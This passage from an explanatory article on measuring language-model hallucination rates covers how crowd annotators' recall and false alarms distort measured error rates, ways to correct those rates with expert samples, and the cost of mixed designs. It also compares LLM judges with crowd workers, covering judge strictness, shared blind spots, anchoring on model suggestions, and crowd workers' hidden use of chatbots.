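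Here "false alarms" means the share of sound claims that annotators wrongly mark as errors. Suppose annotators find 60% of the errors, with 10% false alarms.

| True rate | From real errors | From false alarms | Measured rate | Share of marks that are real errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.0% | 9.5% | 12.5% | 24% |
| 20% | 12.0% | 8.0% | 20.0% | 60% |
| 40% | 24.0% | 6.0% | 30.0% | 80% |

The measured rate makes a good model look more than twice as bad as it is, and a bad model look better than it is. In the middle row, the measured rate is exactly right, even though two fifths of the marks are wrong and two fifths of the errors were missed.

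The distortion also makes progress look smaller than it is. If a developer halves a model's true error rate from 10% to 5%, the measured rate falls only from 15% to 12.5%. As models improve, false alarms make up a growing share of the errors annotators report.

Voting reduces false marks on sound claims more than it reduces missed errors. If three such workers judged independently, their majority would wrongly mark only 2.8% of sound claims, and the measured rate for the good model would fall from 12.5% to 5.9%. But recall would rise only from 60% to 65%, so about a third of the errors would still be unmarked even though the measured rate would be nearly right.

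### Correcting the rate with an expert sample

If the annotators' recall and false-alarm rate are known, rearranging the formula recovers the true rate:

$$\text{true} = \frac{\text{measured} - \text{false alarms}}{\text{recall} - \text{false alarms}}$$

For the good model, the corrected rate is (0.125 − 0.10) / (0.60 − 0.10), or 5%. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect.

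A project estimates the two rates by having experts label a random sample of the claims the crowd has labelled. When errors are rare, the correction is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If the true false-alarm rate were 8% instead of 10%, the corrected error rate would be 8.7%, and if it were 12%, about 1%. An expert who labelled 200 sound claims could estimate a false-alarm rate of 10% only to within about four percentage points, which is too imprecise to be useful here. The two rates also have to be measured on the same kind of text as the project is annotating, because workers who rarely raise false alarms on short news items may raise many on long hotel descriptions.

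A more direct method is to have experts check a sample of the claims that the crowd marked and a sample of those it passed. Suppose the crowd marks 1,250 of 10,000 claims, and experts find errors in 24% of the marked sample and 2.3% of the passed sample. The estimated error rate is 0.125 × 24% plus 0.875 × 2.3%, which is again 5%.

Checking the passed claims is essential, though the experts at trivago did not do this. In the example, passed claims contain 200 of the 500 errors, and there are so many passed claims that the most precise design would use about 70% of the expert checks on them.

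A corrected rate is only as accurate as the expert labels used to correct it. The medical experts in Cecil and Freedman's first pass missed most of the errors, so correcting a crowd's rate to match their labels would have made it look precise but left it inaccurate.

### When a mixed design is worth the money

The gain from combining crowd workers and experts depends on the crowd's accuracy. Suppose again that 5% of claims are errors and that a project can afford 400 expert checks, assumed for simplicity to be always right. The crowd labels 10,000 claims once each, and the project divides the expert checks as efficiently as possible between claims the crowd marked as errors and claims it passed. The margins are 95% intervals.

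| Design | Margin around 5% | Random expert checks needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|
| Experts alone | ±2.1 points | 400 |
| With a weak crowd (60% recall, 10% false alarms) | ±1.8 points | About 560 |
| With a good crowd (90% recall, 2% false alarms) | ±1.0 point | About 1,800 |

At 8 cents per judgement, the crowd's labels cost $800. The weak crowd saves about 160 expert checks, so it is worth hiring only if a check costs more than about $5. The good crowd saves about 1,400, so it is worth hiring once a check costs more than about 58 cents. The weak crowd would be a waste of money if experts earned the $18 an hour that Agarwal and colleagues paid, but worthwhile if the experts were lawyers at $400 an hour.

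A crowd without experts can be enough to rank two systems. The measured hallucination rate rises with the true rate, so the better system should still rank higher if workers make the same mistakes on both. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the true rate from 10% to 5%, a project would need about 430 perfect judgements per system, or about 3,000 from the weak crowd. Those 3,000 labels would cost about $240, roughly the same as 430 expert checks at 55 cents each. The ranking could still be wrong if one system's errors are harder to notice because it writes more fluently.

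The mixed design is most useful when the goal is to find and correct errors. If three workers from the weak crowd judge every claim and an expert checks any claim that at least one of them marked, recall rises to 94%, assuming the workers make mistakes independently. The expert checks about 3,040 of the 10,000 claims and finds 468 of the 500 errors. Without the crowd, an expert would have to check about 9,360 claims to find that many. The 30,000 crowd judgements cost $2,400, so this design is cheaper than experts alone if an expert check costs more than about 38 cents.

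This use of the crowd works because one expert check removes a false alarm, whereas an error the workers miss stays in the text. It therefore suits workers who mark too much, like those in the hotel campaign, better than workers who accept too much. It also depends on the three workers missing different errors. If they all miss the same 40%, the experts never see those errors, and 200 remain instead of 32.

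## Language models as annotators and assistants

A language model can do the first pass in a mixed design instead of a person. It can follow the same guidelines as a crowd worker and mark a short text in seconds, for about a cent or less. Whether this makes crowd workers unnecessary depends on how good the model's marks are, and most published comparisons tested models much weaker than the current ones.

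### Six models and 45 screened workers

In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had crowd workers and six models mark errors in 1,200 short texts. The texts were weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports that language models had written from tables of data. Annotators compared each text with its data, marked the faulty words and chose one of six labels, such as "contradictory" or "not checkable".

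The workers came from Prolific and had approval rates above 99%. After a tutorial, 230 people took a test on five texts, which they passed if their marks had an F1 above 0.5 against the researchers' own marks. Fifty passed, and 45 of them took the job. The standard was demanding, because the researchers' average F1 with each other was only 0.444 on the 12 texts that all seven of them marked.

The F1 scores in the table give partial credit for overlapping marks. The last column comes from a small sample that the researchers checked by hand.

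| Annotator | F1 with workers, same label | F1 with workers, any label | Marks per text | Texts left unmarked | Incorrect marks in sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | | | 2.5 | 29% | 31 of 108 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 2.7 | 7% | 8 of 18 |
| GPT-4o | 0.21 | 0.35 | 1.9 | 5% | 10 of 18 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.30 | 0.45 | 2.4 | 23% | 6 of 18 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 1.2 | 44% | 1 of 18 |
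| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 0.28 | 0.46 | 2.1 | 29% | 1 of 18 |
| o3-mini | 0.33 | 0.46 | 1.5 | 36% | 0 of 18 |

Kasner and colleagues describe the models' agreement with people as only moderate, but two workers who marked the same text did not agree much better with each other. Claude, Gemini and o3-mini mostly matched or exceeded the workers' level of agreement.

In the manual check, 52 of the models' 108 marks were fully correct, compared with 49 of the workers' 108. Kasner and colleagues conclude that models make errors at a similar rate to skilled crowd workers. However, the error rate varied widely between models. The three reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1, Gemini and o3-mini), which work through a problem before answering, made two incorrect marks out of 54, while the other three models made 24 out of 54. The remaining marks were partly right, had the wrong label or were impossible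 to judge.

The reasoning models of early 2025 therefore already raised fewer false alarms than workers who had passed a test. The sample is small, and only one researcher judged each mark, but a gap between 4% and 29% is unlikely to be due to chance.

The check provides less evidence about missed errors. DeepSeek-R1 left 44% of the texts unmarked, so its good record may be partly due to cautious marking. People missed errors too, since only about half of the text that the models correctly marked was also marked by a human annotator.

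Marking 1,000 texts cost about $500 with crowd workers, but only $10.50 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and $3.60 with o3-mini. The $500 seems to cover only wages, because 129 seconds per text at £10.70 an hour comes to about £384, or roughly $500, for 1,000 texts. If the qualification test took 20 minutes, testing 230 people would have cost about £730, more than the £460 in wages for marking all 1,200 texts once.

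Models benefited from clear guidelines, as people do. When Kasner and colleagues removed the detailed guidelines, Llama's F1 on a development set fell from 0.20 to 0.11 and DeepSeek's from 0.25 to 0.20. Even with the detailed guidelines, models sometimes marked rounded numbers as misleading, or marked wind speeds as missing from data that contained them.

### Checking facts with a search engine

An earlier study, *Long-form Factuality in Large Language Models* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2024), made a stronger case for replacing human annotators. It introduced SAFE, a program that uses a language model to split an answer into atomic claims, search Google for each one and decide whether the results support it. SAFE agreed with human labels on 72% of about 16,000 claims. The researchers examined 100 of the claims on which SAFE and the human labels differed, and judged SAFE right on 76. SAFE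 was also more than 20 times cheaper than the human annotators.

Those annotators were the freelancers whom Min and colleagues had paid $4 per biography. The comparison was unfair to them because they had to judge each claim against the subject's Wikipedia page, whereas SAFE could search the whole web. For example, the page on the actor Lanny Flaherty doesn't mention who directed *The Devil's Advocate*, but the page on the film does. A freelancer who labelled the director's name unsupported was following the rules, but would still have been marked wrong.

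In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with annotators who could use the whole internet. Three people judged each of 786 claims from biographies, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.77. SAFE matched the majority judgement on 84% of the claims, which suggests that much of the earlier disagreement arose because SAFE and the annotators used different evidence. Zhao and colleagues' own program, which searches the web only for claims that Wikipedia doesn't support, reached 89%.

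They also found SAFE slow and fairly expensive, at 29 minutes and 49 cents per response. That is about an eighth of what the freelancers cost, a much smaller saving than originally reported. Their own program took seven minutes and cost 7 cents.

The most recent audit is of VeriScore, a successor to SAFE. For *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026), two of the researchers labelled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. They agreed with each other on 78% of the claims, and VeriScore agreed with their consensus on 84%.

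VeriScore's mistakes were mostly false alarms. On claims where the two people agreed, 97% of its acceptances were correct, but only 65% of its rejections were. Like the hotel workers at trivago, it treats a detail it can't find as an error. VeriScore found support for 35% of the claims in one model's biographies, but if the audit's error rates apply there, the true share would be about 57% (0.35 × 0.97 + 0.65 × 0.35).

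The choice of evidence had a similarly large effect. When Amatya and colleagues checked the biographies against Wikipedia articles instead of search results, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 percentage points for most of the models tested, and their ranking changed.

A checker can also look more accurate than it is when annotators rely on the same evidence it used. In *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026), VeriScore agreed with graduate annotators more than another checker did. But the annotators had worked mainly from search results that VeriScore had retrieved, so its higher agreement may only reflect the shared evidence.

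### Results from newer models

The study of medical answers by Agarwal and colleagues appeared at a 2026 conference, but its strongest model was GPT-4, from 2023. GPT-4 had a macro-F1 of 0.56, about the same as lay people (0.57) and well below medically trained annotators (0.70). This result is weak evidence about current models. So is the comparison by Nahum and colleagues, which also used older models, GPT-4 and PaLM 2, though these were already far more consistent than the crowd.

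*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026) tested newer judges on a task much like Kasner and colleagues' task. Models wrote sentences from data about Czech and Slovak subjects, and the judges rated each output's faithfulness from 1 to 5. The researchers rated 648 outputs themselves, using 540 to improve the judges' prompt and keeping 108 for a final test. The table gives weighted kappas, which penalise large disagreements more than small ones.

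| Judge | 540 tuning outputs | 108 held-out outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low reasoning | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.56 | 0.35 |

The first four judges did well, giving exactly the same rating as the researchers on about two thirds of the outputs or more. DeepSeek did worst, even though the researchers had refined the prompt by testing it on DeepSeek. Claude Opus 5 agreed most closely with people but was too expensive to use on the full set of about 102,000 outputs, so Kochelka and colleagues used Kimi K3.

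The best recent evidence directly comparing models with crowd workers comes from political science. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* compares 13 models, 165 crowd workers and three doctoral students, all applying the same written rules to texts from 14 published studies. The tasks included deciding whether a text used moral rhetoric, but none involved detecting hallucinations.

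On the seven tasks where the students agreed most with one another, their alpha averaged 0.61, and every model except the oldest had an alpha of between 0.47 and 0.64 with the students. On the other seven tasks, the students' alpha was 0.28, and the same models had alphas of 0.29 to 0.44 with them. The crowd workers agreed with the students less than the models did on both groups of tasks.

The students had studied political science but had no training on these tasks and didn't discuss difficult cases, so a trained team would probably have agreed more. The workers seem to have had only the written rules. The result is good evidence that models outperform unprepared workers, but the study didn't include workers like those Cattan and colleagues trained. When the researchers wrote better rules for one task, the students' alpha rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models improved too.

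### What a judge can see

A strong model cannot make up for a missing reference text. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives the example of a user who asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system answered that the passages it had retrieved didn't allow an estimate. A judge model given only this cautious answer found nothing wrong in three attempts. When it was also given the passages, it found that one of them listed a price of $100 to $300 per square foot.

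Kumar and colleagues tested three judges on a large collection of labelled claims, with and without the source. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of errors caught and the share of sound claims accepted. Guessing gives 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Supplying the source mattered far more than paying for a better judge, although the most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest.

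The language-model judges kept 98% of their recall when they were given only the most relevant 11% of the source. Showing only these passages might also help human annotators, since reading time is most of the cost of their judgements, although highlighting relevant passages did not make the freelancers in Krishna and colleagues' study more accurate.

### Strict and lenient judges

Language-model judges that agree well with human annotators can still give very different error rates. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2026), in *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, checked 11,943 claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro had made while citing YouTube videos. Three judges, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, compared the claims with the videos' transcripts and descriptions. Each agreed with two human annotators on 80% to 95% of claims, with about 100 claims per annotator. Yet the share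 of claims they judged unsupported ranged from 3.7% to 18.7%.

GPT-5.2 was the strictest judge, partly because it rejected claims that slightly overstated a video's content. It flagged 12 claims that one annotator had accepted. Neither standard is obviously right, but a company's measured error rate could multiply if it switched judges, even if its product stayed the same.

The human check was also too small to rule out many missed errors. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello chose the claims so that Gemini 3 Flash had accepted half of them and rejected half. In one annotator's sample, none of the 50 claims that Gemini 3 Flash had accepted was unsupported. That result is compatible with an error rate of up to about 6% among accepted claims. The judges accepted more than 80% of the full collection, so at that rate Gemini 3 Flash could have missed more than 500 errors.

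Some language-model judges err much more heavily in one direction, either missing errors or raising false alarms. In *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026), GPT judges found only 9.3% of the hallucinations in a set of mental-health chatbot answers. On the separate task of finding omissions, the reasoning model o3 caught all of them, but fewer than one in five of its flags were correct.

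### Shared blind spots

A model may also miss the kinds of mistake it would make itself. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, warns that a judge from the same family as the model it checks may share that model's gaps in knowledge. The judge would then report few errors because it can't recognise them.

Adding judges from other model families should help, but only to the extent that they make different mistakes. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) cites work in which overlapping errors limited the gain from combining judges, as they do with crowds.

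Models' blind spots are hardest to detect when the labels treated as correct also come from models. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) trained small detectors to find errors in mathematical solutions and tested them against labels from GPT-5 and o3. Of the four models that had labelled the training data, o4-mini matched the test labels best, with an F1 of 68 to 76 out of 100, compared with 35 to 56 for the other three.

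These three OpenAI models could all miss some of the same errors, which would inflate o4-mini's score. But o4-mini may also just be better at mathematics, which seems more likely because GPT-4.1, also from OpenAI, did much worse. The test can't establish which explanation is right. People later rated the quality of the mathematics labels at 4.63 out of 5, which is some reassurance, although reviewers can easily overlook an unmarked error when the existing marks look plausible.

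Kochelka and colleagues give the clearest example of what human labels can reveal. They tested whether models are less faithful to data that contradicts what they learned in training, such as a false date for a famous battle. DeepSeek scored sentences from false data 0.18 points lower than those from true data, while the difference in Kimi K3's scores was only 0.05.

The researchers' own ratings showed that even the smaller figure was doubtful. Kimi rated more generously than they did, by 0.35 points on true data but only 0.16 on false data. This 0.19-point difference was almost four times the effect measured from Kimi's ratings. Without human ratings, the researchers could have reported Kimi's bias as a fact about the models it was judging.

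Human validation can easily become the largest expense. Marking 10,000 texts with o3-mini would cost $36. Having an expert check 300 of them at the crowd workers' pace would cost about $925, at the average rate of $86 an hour that Mercor claimed. An unprepared crowd would be cheaper, but validation is the part of the project that most needs accurate judgement.

### Suggestions for people to confirm

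In many projects, a model proposes errors and a person confirms them. The audit by Amatya and colleagues suggests that a person reviewing the claims VeriScore rejected would overturn about one verdict in three, compared with one in 33 for the claims it accepted. Reviewing rejections is therefore an efficient way to remove false alarms, but it can't recover the errors that VeriScore missed.

Models can also point out errors that people overlooked, such as the medical mistakes that only GPT-5 flagged in Cecil and Freedman's study. But it is difficult to tell a useful correction from a persuasive mistake. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash check news summaries from two older collections. Two of the researchers then reviewed 141 summaries on which the models and the original human label did not all agree.

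| Both models disagreed with the original label | Summaries | Reviewers sided with the models |
|---|---|---|
| Models found an error, label said consistent | 44 | 43 |
| Models found no error, label said inconsistent | 40 | 27 |

The first row could mean that the original annotators missed many errors. Most of those summaries came from SummEval, where a summary counted as consistent only if all three experts had given it full marks for consistency. But the reviewers saw the exact words the models had flagged and the models' explanations, with no comparable explanation from the original annotators. A specific complaint is easier to accept than an unexplained label, so the reviewers might have agreed with the models less often if they had judged the summaries before seeing any of this.

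When only one model disagreed with the label, the reviewers agreed with Gemini about three times out of four, but with GPT-5 Mini in only four of 22 cases. When GPT-5 Mini was the only one to disagree, it had usually accepted a summary that the others marked as faulty. As an assistant, it would therefore make few suggestions, and people would have to find more of the errors themselves.

Studies of other annotation tasks confirm that suggestions influence people. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that crowd workers were drawn towards the model's answer, an effect called anchoring, on a deliberately ambiguous task, and suggests that they may be especially susceptible to it. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people corrected a model's labels for tables of emissions data, and those with more favourable views of AI left more of the model's errors uncorrected. Participants also showed a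 weak tendency to report fewer errors when reporting them meant more work.

One remedy is to hide the model's answer until the annotator has answered. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) used this order on a speaker-classification task, and the model still found examples that people had overlooked. This order costs more because the annotator has to do the whole job first, but it preserves an independent human label. A cheaper safeguard is to insert some suggestions that the researchers know are wrong and count how many each annotator accepts.

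Access to a model doesn't guarantee a benefit either, as Liu and colleagues found when they compared GPT-4o with Google.

### When crowd workers use models

Crowd workers may use language models to produce the labels that researchers pay them for. Kasner and colleagues expect workers to rely on models more and more. They cite *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* by Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), which estimated that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers had used a language model to summarise medical abstracts. A follow-up, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2023), put the figure at about 30% on a similar task. Asking workers not to use models, and making it harder to do so, roughly halved that share.

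These estimates are three years old and concern writing tasks, where a chatbot saves workers a lot of effort. It saves less on a single yes-or-no question, but workers might still want to hand over the reading needed to check a summary against a long article. Chatbot use could now be higher or lower than in 2023, and yes-or-no labels have no writing style that could reveal it.

Even moderate use of language models by workers would weaken a majority vote. Suppose three workers judge each claim and a third of all workers submit the same model's answer. On about 26% of claims, at least two of the three will give the model's answer, so it becomes the label. If 46% of workers do this, the share rises to 44%. Agreement between workers will also rise, which researchers could mistake for better annotation.

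If crowd workers use a language model to produce their labels, the labels might become more accurate when the model is better than the workers, but they would be misleading for validating that model as a judge. Suppose a judge agrees with genuine human labels 75% of the time, but a quarter of the labels in the test came from the judge model itself. Its measured agreement would rise to about 81% even though its judgements had not improved.

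Researchers have tried to discourage workers from consulting language models. Kasner and colleagues told workers to skip any fact they were considering checking with Google or ChatGPT. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* describes bot detection and a block on copying and pasting. Such a block slows cheating, but a worker can still photograph the screen. Asking for written explanations no longer proves much, because a model can write those too. Test items on which common models are known to fail would be more informative, since a worker who repeats a model's characteristic mistakes has probably consulted it.
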